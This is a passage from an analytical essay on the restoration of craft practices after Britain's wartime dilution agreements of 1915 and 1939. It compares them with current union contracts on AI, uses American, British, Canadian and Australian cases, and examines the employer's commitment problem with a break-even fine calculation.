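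The industries that grew fastest are perhaps more informative. Kozak gives figures showing that motor manufacture grew from 220,000 insured workers in 1924 to 380,000 in 1939, and electrical goods and electricity supply from 173,600 in 1924 to 367,000 in 1937. These totals include every grade of worker. But the newer industries, concentrated around London and in the Midlands, relied heavily on repetition work, while older branches such as marine engineering and textile machinery contracted. Employment could therefore shift away from craft work without any firm breaking its promise of 1915, as turners in Lancashire lost their jobs for lack of loom orders and women in west London were hired to assemble electrical parts.

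Many of the displaced men left engineering. In November 1936 an MP asked the government to bring skilled men like these back to the work they had trained for, at adequate wages. Thomas Inskip, now the minister responsible for coordinating Britain's defence, acknowledged that a large number had left during the depression because there was no work for them. Since July 1934, however, the number of insured people employed in engineering had risen by 150,000, or more than 18 per cent, to the highest level since records began in 1923 (Hansard, 1936). Inskip left wages to the employers and the unions.

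## Did Britain's second attempt, after 1940, bind employers better?

According to Inman's *Labour in the Munitions Industries* (1957), rearmament soon created a shortage of skilled engineers, which became serious as new munitions capacity came into use early in the Second World War. This time the employers and the AEU agreed on dilution before the fighting began, and Parliament passed a restoration law halfway through the war. But the duty it imposed had not taken effect by the end of 1950.

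### The relaxation agreements

Some works began dilution before 1940. Frederick Lee, who had carried out dilution on the shop floor and was a junior labour minister by 1950, told the Commons that a large engineering establishment had agreed in October 1937 to promote semi-skilled men to skilled work. In 1939 the same factory let women work alongside men on radar production.

The AEU and the engineering employers' federation signed the first national agreement on 28 August 1939, six days before Britain declared war. Under its main term, which Lee read out (Hansard, 1950), an employer could put "an alternative class of worker" on skilled men's jobs if skilled men were demonstrably unavailable and production was suffering, subject to reservations agreed by both sides. A second agreement, on 11 September, provided for regular reviews. On 22 May 1940 the parties agreed that women could do jobs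 formerly done by youths or men.

The permission therefore depended on a shortage of skilled men, and it could end one job at a time. Suppose a factory registered four women on milling machines in 1941, and skilled millers came home from the army in 1946 looking for work. The union could ask the firm to end that one relaxation without waiting for an Act of Parliament or for other factories to do the same. Lee said the two sides might have been ending relaxations this way "daily" since the war.

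The changes were also better documented than in the First World War, when employers wrote the record. One union held more than 19,000 signed relaxation forms at its head office, each covering between one and 50 men. The forms for women registered jobs rather than individual women, and one form from a Manchester firm listed 15 types of work. Lee could not give an exact total, but he estimated that the changes affected hundreds of thousands of people in engineering alone.

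Ernest Bevin, the trade union leader who became Minister of Labour in 1940, said that the change had caused almost no disputes over dilution. Inman is more guarded and writes that the unions accepted the promotion of semi-skilled workers only after "a period of doubt and hesitation".

### What the 1942 Act required

The agreements rested on an understanding that the old practices would return after the war, and the government later added its own pledge. Bevin thought this needed legal backing because some employers would not "play the game" and could gain an advantage over those who did. He introduced a bill in December 1941, and it became law on 26 February 1942.

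Bevin drew two lessons from the earlier war. In 1915 ministers had needed a long series of conferences with separate unions. By 1939 they could deal with a National Joint Advisory Council, on which the TUC and the British Employers' Confederation represented workers and employers, and both organisations helped draft the bill. Bevin also wanted people who understood the workshop to settle disputes before any court became involved.

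| | 1919 Act | 1942 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for restoring a practice | Two months after the Act passed | Two months after a date chosen by the Minister of Labour |
| Duty to maintain it | One year | 18 months |
| How a dispute was settled | Munitions tribunal | Conciliation, then binding arbitration |
| When the employer risked a fine | When he failed to restore the practice | When he disobeyed an arbitration award |
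| Maximum fine | £25 a day | £25, then £25 a day, in the bill |

Bevin chose 18 months because he expected factories to need four to twelve months to re-equip for peacetime work, and nobody would know until then which practices still mattered. After the 18 months, "the full play of industrial relations" would resume (Hansard, 1942). As in 1919, an employer could escape the duty if the union that had maintained the practice agreed. Bevin thought the unions might want to keep some wartime changes.

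One drawback of arbitration for the unions was that an employer who did nothing risked no fine until a union had reported him, conciliation had failed and an arbitrator had ruled against him. The delay might also have shortened the guarantee. In 1950 the Minister of Labour, George Isaacs, described the 18 months as running from the end of the two months allowed for restoration. If the Act worked that way, an employer who stalled for a year would have had to maintain the restored practice for only six months, a loophole that the 1919 Act had closed.

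The Act covered all industrial undertakings, including those that had opened during the war. According to Hansard (1942), the government also extended it to practices that munitions firms had given up by written agreement after 30 April 1939. It did so because coppersmiths in the west of England, who had signed a dilution agreement that spring, would have lost their claim under the original bill. The Ministry of Labour Gazette's *Employment, Wages, Cost of Living, and Trade Disputes in February* (1942) called this extension the most important of a few minor amendments, so the fines probably became law much as the bill had proposed them.

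### Doubts in the Commons

The Labour MP Ellis Smith, a craft unionist, welcomed the bill on 3 February 1942 but doubted it would work. He said engineers had got few benefits from the 1919 Act and had been locked out in 1922. In his experience, "once conditions are changed" the old ones seldom came back. He called the maximum fine "infinitesimal" and wanted it raised many times over. Rhys Davies, another Labour member, feared magistrates who were employers might fine a fellow employer 25 shillings.

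The account of the bill's only outright opponent, the engineering employer Austin Hopkinson, supported their doubts. He told the House that a tribunal had convicted him under the 1919 Act. This was almost certainly the case of the disabled ex-servicemen that Viscount Curzon had raised in 1920. Hopkinson said a union official swore that working a planing machine required a seven-year apprenticeship, although Lancashire firms had always recruited their planers from the shop floor. He said he paid the fine and added, "Naturally, I went on perpetrating the offence." By his account, he heard no more about the Act after the case came up in Parliament. Hopkinson was a hostile witness recalling events more than twenty years earlier, but Beardmore's also kept its dilutees while the 1919 Act was in force.

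Hopkinson objected that every trade practice raised the cost of production, and that higher costs just after a war would put people out of work. Joe Tinker, a Labour member, answered that without such practices the men would probably have stopped work, which would have cost more. Nobody seconded Hopkinson's motion to reject the bill.

A woman MP said that when a woman took over a man's job, the employer often altered the process slightly, called it a different job and paid her less. After the war, she said, a union might argue that the job had not changed and claim it back for men. She did not want women to keep the places of men who had gone to fight, but she feared that the bill would become "a kind of stone wall" against women even where new methods had made the work suitable for them.

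A week later, an MP from the engineering trade foresaw the opposite difficulty. Car factories had switched to making tanks and aircraft engines, and by the end of the war it would be hard to say what their trade practices had been, even "with the best will in the world".

### A date that kept moving

The duty to restore the old practices depended on the minister declaring the war over for the purposes of the Act. In December 1946 Isaacs told the Commons that he would choose a day in December 1947 (Hansard, 1946). Employers would then have had until about February 1948 to restore the practices and would have had to keep them until the summer of 1949. Asked in April 1947 how this would affect production, he said he expected employers and unions in each industry to reach agreement first (Hansard, 1947).

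The day never came. In February 1948 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, said that the government had deferred it to 31 December 1948 on the joint council's recommendation (Hansard, 1948). Ministers kept extending the deadline every year under emergency legislation, with the consent of both sides of industry. By autumn 1950 it was December 1951.

Because these extensions legally prolonged the "war period", the Act also applied to changes that firms made in peacetime. A firm that first put women on a process in 1948 might later have had to undo the change, even though it had nothing to do with the war.

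According to Hansard, a second Act received royal assent on 15 December 1950. It removed this anomaly by excluding changes made after 15 August 1945, and it abolished the deadline. The duty would now begin only if the minister consulted the joint council and then recommended an order, and neither House objected to the draft within 40 days. The order could cover one trade or even one practice.

The new cut-off created its own anomaly. Suppose three factories had each switched from men to women in 1950 on the kind of machine that men had worked in 1939. Under an order, factories opened in 1935 and 1942 would have had to bring back the men unless the union agreed otherwise, while one opened in 1947 could have kept the women on. Malcolm McCorquodale, speaking for the Conservatives, expected ordinary bargaining to even this out.

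He also asked what would happen if the unions wanted the old practices back and the employers did not. Isaacs said he would "certainly have to consider" an order, which left the decision with him. McCorquodale hoped the practices would stay in "cold storage" until they passed into oblivion, and Lee hoped nobody would ever have to make the order. No minister had made one by the end of 1950, and it is unclear whether a later government did.

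### The dilutees who stayed

Nobody seems to have counted how many practices returned by agreement after 1945, how many the unions waived and how many lapsed. Ministers and MPs described all three outcomes. John Cooper, a Labour MP, said that men had gradually gone back to their old jobs and that women had left industry. Isaacs said that women were still doing men's work in engineering and passenger transport, and that many dilutees remained in the engineering factories. The unions had admitted these dilutees as members.

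Lee knew of no union that had asked to end its dilution agreement. The question had come up at several union conferences, and each time an overwhelming majority had voted to continue the agreement.

MPs of both parties gave full employment as the main reason. Charles Gibson, a Labour member who had taken part in strikes over restoration after 1918, said there had been nothing like that trouble since 1945. He thought that if large numbers had been out of work, the unions would inevitably have demanded some of their old rules back. Another Labour member, Percy Daines, did not believe full employment was permanent, and said that workers who had lived through the 1930s would never lose their sense of insecurity. This may explain why the unions kept a right they did not then want to use.

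It was also becoming harder to see how they could use it. The Conservative John Grimston said in October 1950 that he would hesitate to swear to what had been done eleven years earlier, even in an industry he knew extremely well. Isaacs assured him that only recorded practices counted (Hansard, 1950). That assurance was probably wrong. Bevin had said in 1942 that the bill was not limited to written practices, and three weeks after Isaacs spoke, Lee told the House that the Act had never made registration compulsory. Isaacs then admitted that very few changes had been reported to his ministry's local offices.

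Grimston also cited fitters' mates whom firms had promoted to fitters during the war. They had already done the work for eight years, and might have done it for twelve by the time an order came. Restoration could then mean sending them back to their old grade, with less pay and less standing.

Another of his examples concerned diamond dies, which Britain had imported before the war. New workshops had opened to make them, and women pierced the stones. Under the 1942 Act, a union might claim this work for men because men had polished diamonds before the war and the jobs were similar. The women would then lose the work, even though no man in Britain had given it up.

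### Records, dates and jobs

The forms from the second war were better evidence than the employers' records from the first, because a union could produce its own copy. But they mainly showed which workers had moved on to which jobs. Neither war's records could readily settle what an old rule meant once the firm had changed its product or divided the work. By 1950 no arbitrator had used the forms to judge a claim under the duty to restore the old rules, because that duty had never taken effect.

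The choice of starting date probably mattered more. Parliament fixed the date in 1919, so the duty took effect, but most of the guaranteed year fell in the post-war boom, and the engineers' bargaining strength collapsed soon after the year ended. The 1942 Act avoided using up the guarantee at the wrong time, but the unions could not start it themselves, and each postponement made the pre-war baseline harder to prove. A guarantee that workers could invoke when unemployment in their trade passed an agreed level would have suited the engineers better than either Act.

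The labour market explains much of the difference between the two outcomes. Engineers after 1945 could tolerate dilutees because there was work for both, whereas in the slump of 1921 every semi-skilled man on a lathe seemed to be keeping a turner unemployed. The 1942 Act was therefore never tested in the conditions the unions wanted it for. If a slump had come in the 1950s, the unions would have had to reclaim some of the jobs from their own members.

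## What do union agreements on AI promise now, and can a change be reversed?

The British agreements of 1915 and 1939 let employers change who did a job on the understanding that the old practice would return. Union agreements on AI mostly restrict employers for as long as a contract lasts, and leave open what happens afterwards. None of the agreements described here requires employers to give work taken over by an AI system back to people on a set date, or limits an AI tool to a trial period. Employers and unions keep many contracts private, so some may contain such a clause.

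### Reserving work for people

The closest equivalent to a craft rule in a current contract is probably a sentence in the 2023–27 agreement between the City University of New York (CUNY) and its staff union. Under it, the teacher of every course, "regardless of modality, will be in an Instructional Staff title" (quoted in a toolkit from the American Federation of Teachers, AFT, 2026). The sentence is easier to enforce because it does not mention AI. The union has to show only that a course has no teacher with such a title, whatever the university's motives. But the sentence reserves only the post for instructional staff, not each task within it. One lecturer could take on 300 students with an AI system doing the marking, much as one turner in 1916 might set up lathes for a dozen dilutees.

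The dockworkers' contract on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States bans fully automated terminals and equipment until September 2030. It defines full automation as machinery "devoid of human interaction", so the ban still allows a good deal of automation, such as cranes that stack containers by themselves but need a person at a screen for the last few feet. One person may be able to watch several of these cranes. The contract covers this equipment with staffing rules.

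Hollywood's writers protected their pay and credit in their 2023 agreement with the studios, which ended a 148-day strike, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). Under the agreement, a script produced by an AI system does not count as an earlier writer's work. A studio that gives a writer such a script to rewrite must disclose where it came from, and cannot use it to reduce the writer's credit or pay. The studio also cannot make a writer use AI software. This pay protection is close to the fixed rate for the job that George Barnes of the ASE favoured in 1897.

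The writers' next agreement changed little on AI. The Writers Guild of America's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2026) states that the agreement "preserves all protections negotiated in 2023". The one addition is that a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for the writers. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the guild's summary of the deal "fairly light" on AI.

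The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also reached an AI agreement with the studios in 2023. A studio must get an actor's consent to make and use a digital replica, and must describe the intended use. To use a wholly synthetic performer in a role that a human actor would have played, it must notify the union and bargain over payment, but neither this rule nor the consent rule reserves the role for a person.

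### Protecting the worker but not the task

Other agreements let the employer use AI freely but restrict dismissals. In 2026 seven booksellers at Solid State Books in Washington ratified a three-year contract that bars the shop from dismissing them, demoting them or cutting their regular hours "as a result of the introduction, implementation, or expansion" of AI. UFCW's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026) reports that the national union's bargaining staff supplied the wording, so other shops may well get the same clause. At Eastern Illinois University, a 2026 memorandum quoted by AFT rules out layoffs that are "a direct result" of using generative AI.

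Both clauses depend on proving a cause. Suppose a bookshop installs an AI ordering system in March, has a poor summer and cuts everybody's hours in October. The manager will blame the summer. The booksellers will have to show that the shop needed fewer hours because the system had taken over the ordering. In 1919, employers could similarly argue that a change had not been made "in consequence of the present War". The word "direct" in the Eastern Illinois clause makes proof harder still, since a university could use AI to merge two offices and then attribute the layoffs to the merger.

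The clauses also protect people who already have jobs, but neither obliges the employer to fill a post when somebody leaves. AI is eroding clerical work at Yale through posts left unfilled, according to Local 34-UNITE HERE's *Artificial University*.

The Culinary Union's 2023 contracts with the large casino companies in Las Vegas give workers whose jobs disappear because of new technology $2,000 for each year of service, so someone with ten years at a casino would leave with $20,000. The union and the companies agreed this buy-out before anyone knew which jobs would go. The payment is certain and easy to calculate, but the worker does not get the job back.

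### Notice and consultation

The most common promise is that the employer will tell the union about a new tool and discuss it, but the strength of that promise varies a great deal. The news company Politico must give its journalists 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing a tool that materially affects their duties or could lead to layoffs. At Oregon State University, a joint committee meets once a year to discuss generative AI, and the clause AFT quotes gives the committee no power to make decisions.

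Heartland Community College in Illinois has agreed to disclose more than most employers. If a joint committee asks, the college must provide vendor contracts and explain what a tool is meant to do and how it is likely to affect teachers' roles. William Pringle proposed something similar for new machinery in 1916, but the government rejected it as unworkable. These disclosures would help a union establish later which duties the tool had taken over, but would not oblige the college to reverse any changes.

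The 2025–29 agreement for librarians, archivists and museum staff at the University of Michigan leaves the appropriate use of AI in their own work to their "independent professional judgement". A librarian who tries a cataloguing tool and finds it unreliable can stop using it without a grievance or a vote. This is the closest of these terms to a trial, although each person decides only for themselves. It would not let the librarians recover work that the university had moved to another department or to a contractor.

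Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, negotiated the most elaborate arrangement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its workers. Their *AI and Technology* (2025) promises that "employee input will be incorporated into the AI and technology lifecycle", which may run from identifying a problem to evaluating the tool. AI is to complement clinical judgment, with "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". Kaiser must also inform the union of any new AI technology for monitoring productivity or performance.

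A task force of five managers and five union representatives discusses projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets. It can recommend changes to a project but cannot stop one. Thousands of existing teams of managers and frontline staff are to suggest uses for AI.

Kaiser and the unions kept these terms despite a bitter dispute over pay. Workers went on strike in October 2025 and again early in 2026. During the second strike, Kaiser ended national talks and began negotiating with each local union separately. In March the parties attached the AI terms to every local agreement. Kaiser Permanente (2026) counted 52 new agreements.

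Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, call the result of the AI talks a landmark, but acknowledge that its opening statement of values does not establish "clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails". They observed the talks from inside and are fairly sympathetic, since Kochan had presented ideas for worker involvement to both sides beforehand.

Kaiser's workers have firmer protection in an older employment and income security agreement, still in force, which guards them against layoffs during restructuring or technological change. Like the bookshop's clause, it protects the employee's livelihood, so a records clerk could keep a job and an income at Kaiser after an AI system took over the records.

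### Speed against early involvement

Kaiser's managers told the unions that they needed to evaluate, buy and install new technology quickly. They mentioned competitors and said delays could harm patients and frustrate clinicians. Some purchases also involved confidential talks with vendors or needed specialist knowledge. According to Kochan and colleagues, managers stated this wish for speed more often and more directly than any other interest.

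The union representatives replied that involving staff early would save time. They described tools that Kaiser had bought without first consulting the people who would use them, and cases where managers asked for comments and then ignored them. Managers accepted that haste could lead to expensive rework, but the two sides disagreed over what "early" meant. The unions wanted a say when Kaiser first defined the problem a tool was meant to solve. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was the start of implementation planning. One manager warned that a contractual right to involvement "at inception" would produce grievances, because ideas and pilot projects began in so many places.

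That was a reasonable objection to the wording, but it left the unions without a clear right to be there at the start. The unions repeatedly asked for an inventory of the AI tools already in use, and managers repeatedly answered that it might not be feasible. If Kaiser cannot list its tools, nobody could later draw up a reliable record of the tasks those tools had taken over from people, so a promise to restore those tasks would have no usable baseline.

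*The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that employers in Canada have resisted firm protections on the grounds that technology is moving too fast and its effects are still unknown. The University of Toronto nevertheless accepted a letter of intent in 2026, when more than 6,100 staff were preparing to strike over job security. The letter recognises a need for human judgment in reviewing employment decisions, for training, and for monitoring AI's effects on administrative work, but it does not prohibit any automation.

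The Canadian employers' argument is a good reason to avoid permanent rules written around today's products. It is also a fairly good reason to try a tool for a year, measure what it does and then decide, but none of these agreements provides for such a trial. A union would still want a limit before the tool arrives, because it has less bargaining power once managers have reorganised the work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* makes the general case for the unions, arguing that workers know best how AI affects their jobs but need organised power to win protection in a labour market that already favours employers.

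Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), part of its bargaining with student workers, would let the university use AI "in its sole discretion". The union could raise concerns in a committee, and the university would bargain over AI's effects on working conditions where federal law required it. In return, the union would withdraw its own AI clause. The university had used nearly the same wording in an August 2025 memo. The two sides were still negotiating their contract in November 2026, according to Harvard University's *Harvard Graduate Students Union (HGSU-UAW)* (2026).

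### What expires

Unlike the 1915 bargain, which put a time limit on the employer's permission, the AI agreements almost always put one on the workers' protection.

| Agreement or proposal | End date | What expires |
|---|---|---|
| Solid State Books | Three years after it began in 2026 | The booksellers' protection from AI-related layoffs and cuts in hours |
| Film and television writers | 1 May 2030 | The rules protecting pay and credit |
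| Atlantic and Gulf dockworkers | September 2030 | The ban on full automation |
| Kaiser Permanente's local agreements | After four years | The workers' say in new technology |
| Oregon State University | 2029 | The joint committee on generative AI |
| Harvard University's proposal | With the contract | The duty to discuss AI, and the union's acceptance of the university's discretion |

Harvard's proposal is the exception because the union would give the employer a permission. But the proposal would not require the employer to remove any AI system when that permission lapses.

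A contract's terms can continue past its end date. The writers' memorandum, WGA (2026), sets a four-year term, and it includes the 2023 protections because the parties agreed to keep them. Under Yale University and UNITE HERE Locals 34 and 35's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2022), Yale's contract with its clerical and maintenance unions runs until 17 January 2027 and then "from year to year" unless somebody terminates it. Where a contract does expire, the workers' position depends heavily on the country's labour law.

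### After a contract expires in the United States

Most private employers in the United States must follow the terms of an expired union contract while they negotiate a new one. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the Supreme Court held that an employer breaks the National Labor Relations Act by changing working conditions that are under negotiation without first bargaining over them. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, applies the same principle after a contract ends.

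The bookshop, for example, probably could not drop its AI clause the day after the contract ended and lay off three booksellers the following week. It would have to bargain until the two sides agreed or reached a genuine deadlock. After a deadlock, it could impose its final offer, even if that offer contained no protection from AI. The law therefore delays the loss of the clause and gives the union time to organise a strike, but it does not preserve the clause permanently.

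A union can waive this protection, and the Board allows an employer to act sooner in a few narrow cases, such as an economic emergency. The union's promise not to strike usually lapses with the contract, as does the employer's promise to send new disputes to an arbitrator. In 1980, nearly a year after its union contract had expired, the printing firm Litton stopped using one of the two printing processes at its plant in Santa Clara, California, and laid off ten workers. The union wanted an arbitrator to decide whether the layoffs had broken the old contract's seniority rules. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Litton did not have to arbitrate. A union that discovers a new AI tool after its contract has expired may have to complain to the Board, which is often slow, instead of going to an arbitrator.

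Clauses that apply only "for the term of this contract", like the one on Oregon State's committee, are less secure. Nurses at Finley Hospital in Iowa had a one-year contract with similar wording, which gave them annual raises for its duration. The Board thought the hospital had to continue the raises while it negotiated a new contract, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 2016. As a public university, Oregon State comes under state law, but the same phrase in a private employer's contract could cause the same dispute.

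A clause that gives managers discretion normally lapses too, so they must again bargain before making further changes. But the changes they have already made become part of the existing conditions that both sides must respect. For example, an agreement might let a private hospital use an AI system to code patient records "for the life of this agreement", which is three years. If the system is doing all the coding when the agreement ends, its use will count as an existing condition unless the agreement clearly required the hospital to stop, and the union will have to bargain to get the coding back.

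The union would have a stronger position if the agreement required staff to resume the coding three months before it expired. The hospital would have to comply while the agreement was in force and an arbitrator could still hear a complaint. When the agreement ended, coding by people would be the existing practice. None of the agreements in the table has such a clause, so no tribunal has tested one under them.

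The Board has changed its test for how clearly a union must give up its right to bargain. In 2019 it decided that an employer could make a change without bargaining if the change fell broadly within the scope of a contract clause. In December 2024, in Endurance Environmental Solutions, it returned to an older test that requires a "clear and unmistakable" waiver. The federal appeals court in Washington, where an employer can appeal any Board order, has long preferred the looser test. Harvard's phrase "sole discretion" would probably satisfy either test while the contract lasted, but a general clause about new equipment might satisfy only the looser one. The Board also spent most of 2025 without enough members to decide cases.

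When an employer has acted unlawfully, the Board can order it to undo the change. The best-known precedent is *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB*. In 1959 the company gave its maintenance work to a contractor when its union agreement expired. Five years later the Supreme Court upheld an order to bring the work back and reinstate the former employees with back pay. The Court stressed that the company had only replaced one set of workers with another and had made no capital investment. An employer that had rebuilt its operation around AI would argue that restoration was too burdensome, but that argument would be weaker if the employer had only taken out a software subscription.

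State law covers public employers and can be more generous. New York requires them to continue all the terms of an expired agreement until they reach a new one, so CUNY's rule about instructors would stay in force after its contract expired.

### Enforcing a promise in Britain

British law gives collective agreements much less force. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, a court must presume that the parties did not intend their agreement to be legally binding, unless it is in writing and includes a statement that they did. If a British publisher promised a union that staff would resume all first-draft translations in 2029 and broke the promise, the union generally could not sue, but it could strike, subject to the rules on ballots and notice.

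An individual worker may be able to enforce terms from a collective agreement, because they can become part of the worker's own employment contract. This works best for pay. In 2007 Tesco offered permanent extra pay to warehouse workers who relocated instead of taking redundancy. In 2021 it tried to end the payments in exchange for a lump sum worth 18 months of them. It planned to dismiss and rehire anyone who refused, but the Supreme Court blocked that plan in 2024.

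Promises about jobs are harder to enforce. An agreement at the carmaker MG Rover said there would be no compulsory redundancies, but in 2004 the Court of Appeal held that this promise had not become part of a worker's individual contract. A rule about who performs a task would probably not become part of individual contracts either, because it concerns how a whole department is organised. To make a reversion clause enforceable, a British union would need the agreement to state that it was legally binding, or would need to get Parliament to require the reversal by law, as the engineers did in 1919.

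### Asking for notice in Ontario

In 2026 the Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) asked for a clause requiring hospitals to notify it whenever they expected to use AI. Ontario hospital workers cannot legally strike, so a three-member arbitration board settled the new contract, which covered 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals.

On 17 August the board refused the request. It found the existing article on technological change broad enough to cover AI-related changes, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). No hospital had to withdraw a tool or restore a job, because the board was setting contract terms rather than ruling on a breach.

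OPSEU lost, but the decision will make it harder for a hospital to argue that the old article does not apply to AI. The union failed to get a guarantee of warning while a hospital is still only considering a tool. Staff at the University of Toronto, who could strike, did win new language on AI.

### Two tools at Politico

Politico's journalists already had a right to be notified when they challenged two AI products. One, Live Summaries, published accounts of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the website without human editing. The other generated 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers. The journalists' union filed its first grievances in August 2024, a few months after the contract took effect.

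On 26 November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the contract in both cases. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that management had not given notice, bargained or provided the required human oversight. The summaries contained factual errors that nobody corrected, and the subscriber reports also had "glaring errors". Ponsford's trade press report, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (2025), also relied on the union for the arbitrator's findings.

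The parties then negotiated the remedy. After several months Politico agreed to close the report generator and not to bring back the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). The union won this reversal with an ordinary contract clause, though it took well over a year. Reversing the change was simpler than returning a lathe to a turner, because the products had been additions to the journalists' work. Politico could switch them off without rehiring or retraining anybody, or taking work away from a new group of employees.

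The arbitrator also wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The word "yet" suggests that a more accurate tool might have fared better on quality. Politico would still have broken its duty to give notice and bargain, but if it had met that duty, it could have launched the tool after 60 days, provided an editor checked the output. The clause lets the journalists bargain over a good tool but gives them no clear right to have it removed.

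### Forty-five jobs at an Australian bank

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 customer-service jobs. It had introduced an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the matter to the Fair Work Commission, the national labour tribunal, arguing that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope.

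In August the bank admitted that the jobs were not redundant, apologised, and let the workers choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave, so the tribunal never had to rule. Under Australian law, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anybody to do the job, and the overtime was good evidence that the bank still needed people to do this work. The union therefore did not need a special clause on AI.

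The bank restored the jobs but did not promise to withdraw the bot. The reversal was quick because only about a month had passed and the same people were available to do the same work. If the bot had handled most calls well for three years, the bank could have shown that it no longer needed the 45 jobs, and the union's argument would have failed.

Poor AI performance helped the unions at both Politico and the Commonwealth Bank. A temporary automation agreement would be harder to keep if the tool worked well, since the employer's promise would then be the only reason to stop using it.

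## When does an employer gain by breaking or buying out a promise to revert?

An employer pays nothing for a reversion clause when it signs. By the time the clause takes effect, the firm has bought the new method, learned to run it and found out how much it saves. Keeping the promise then means giving up a known weekly saving, which the firm will compare with the cost of breaking the promise.

### The commitment problem

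Economists call it a commitment problem when one side wants the other to rely on its promise, but both can see that it will later have reasons to break that promise. The problem arises in a dilution or AI agreement because the workers give up control of the work first, and the employer then invests in the new method. The promise falls due last, when the employer needs the old workers less and a strike would do less damage.

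One part of the problem is hold-up, in which one party exploits an investment that the other cannot easily take elsewhere. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), Klein, Crawford and Alchian give the example of a printer who installs a press for a publisher at $5,500 a day, just enough to cover costs. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and push the price down towards $3,500, because the printer would lose even more by leaving. A sound contract does not fully prevent this, because the threat of delay during a lawsuit also gives bargaining power.

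Employers can do the same to workers whose skills are worth most at their current firm. Klein and colleagues suggest that unions arise partly to prevent this, because a union outlasts any single worker and can threaten a strike. But that threat works best when the firm still needs its staff. If an employer has handed a whole department to an AI system, a strike by that department's workers would do it little harm, unless the union also represents people elsewhere in the firm.

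Workers can hold up an employer too. In another of the paper's examples, a grower has spent $300,000 on a peach crop worth $400,000. If the pickers can keep everyone else out of the orchard, they can demand $390,000 to bring in the harvest. They can do this only once, because the grower will not invest again. A union with an absolute right to switch off a working AI system would be in a similar position when the permission to use it ended.

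In *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, Grout (1984) analysed this kind of bargaining between a firm and a union. Without binding contracts, the firm acts as if capital cost more than its purchase price, and the difference grows as the union gets stronger. Beyond a certain point, extra power leaves the union worse off. A very strong right of reversion could therefore discourage the employer from adopting the new method, leaving the workers no gains to share.

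A promise can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that the best plan today may not be the best one to carry out later, even if the planner's aims stay the same, a problem known as time inconsistency. For example, a government that wants to keep houses off a flood plain might announce that it will not build flood defences. But defences become worth building once houses are there, and people build the houses because they foresee this.

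Patents are closer to the employer's case. A government offers a monopoly to encourage an invention, but once the invention exists, the public would gain if everybody could copy it. The promise to revert is likewise meant to win the workers' cooperation, and once they have cooperated, only the cost of keeping it remains. Kydland and Prescott argued for binding rules over case-by-case decisions. The British Act of 1942 left a great deal to discretion by letting a minister choose when the duty to restore began.

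The two sides can also agree to drop the promise to revert. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, start from the fact that no contract can cover every contingency. The parties can always agree to replace a contract, which severely limits what they can build into the original. Even a clause that forbids a buy-out lasts only until both sides want one. The reversion clause still matters in that negotiation because it determines what each side can expect if they fail to agree.

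The commitment problem also hurts employers. Workers who expect a firm to break its promise may refuse to grant the temporary permission, as the engineering unions did in December 1914. A firm may therefore benefit from making its own promise expensive to break.

### A break-even test

A simple calculation shows whether a fine is large enough to deter a breach. It uses five quantities:

- *n* is the number of jobs the employer has promised to give back.
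- *s* is the employer's weekly saving on each job by not doing so.
- *F* is the daily fine.
- *d* is the number of days in the week for which the fine runs.
- *p* is the probability that the employer actually has to pay.

An employer gains by breaking the promise when *ns* is greater than *pFd*, before counting the one-off cost of reverting. The break-even number of jobs is therefore *pFd*/*s*.

Under the 1919 Act, the maximum fine was £25 a day, or £150 for a six-day week. If an employer saved £1.50 a week on each job and was certain to be punished, the saving would equal the fine at 100 jobs. If the chance of punishment was one in ten, the expected fine would be £15 a week and the employer would break even at ten jobs.

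The £1.50 saving is only illustrative. According to Hansard (1925), fitters and turners in the main engineering districts earned 89s. 5d. a week in June 1920 and labourers 70s. 8d. The difference is about £0.94, which would raise the break-even to 160 jobs if punishment is certain and to 16 if the chance of it is one in ten. A semi-skilled machine operator probably earned more than a labourer, which would reduce the saving, but higher output could have increased it.

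The maximum penalty did not rise with the number of jobs, and tribunals could impose much less. At a weekly saving of £1.50 a job, the £50 that Smith, Barker and Willson paid would have equalled one week's saving on about 33 jobs.

The cost of reverting makes breach even more attractive. Suppose an employer would have to spend £520 on moving machines and retraining people, and expects the risk of fines to end after a year. Breaking the promise saves him the equivalent of £10 a week over that year. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, breach is then profitable from the fourth job. If the guarantee lasted only six months, the saving would be £20 a week, more than the expected fine of £15, and breach would be profitable for even a single job. A short guarantee is weak partly because the employer has less time over which to spread the cost of keeping it.

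The test leaves out strikes, legal costs, damage to the firm's reputation and any sense of obligation. These can make employers keep promises they would break if they faced only the fine, as union strength probably did in 1919.

### When the saving grows

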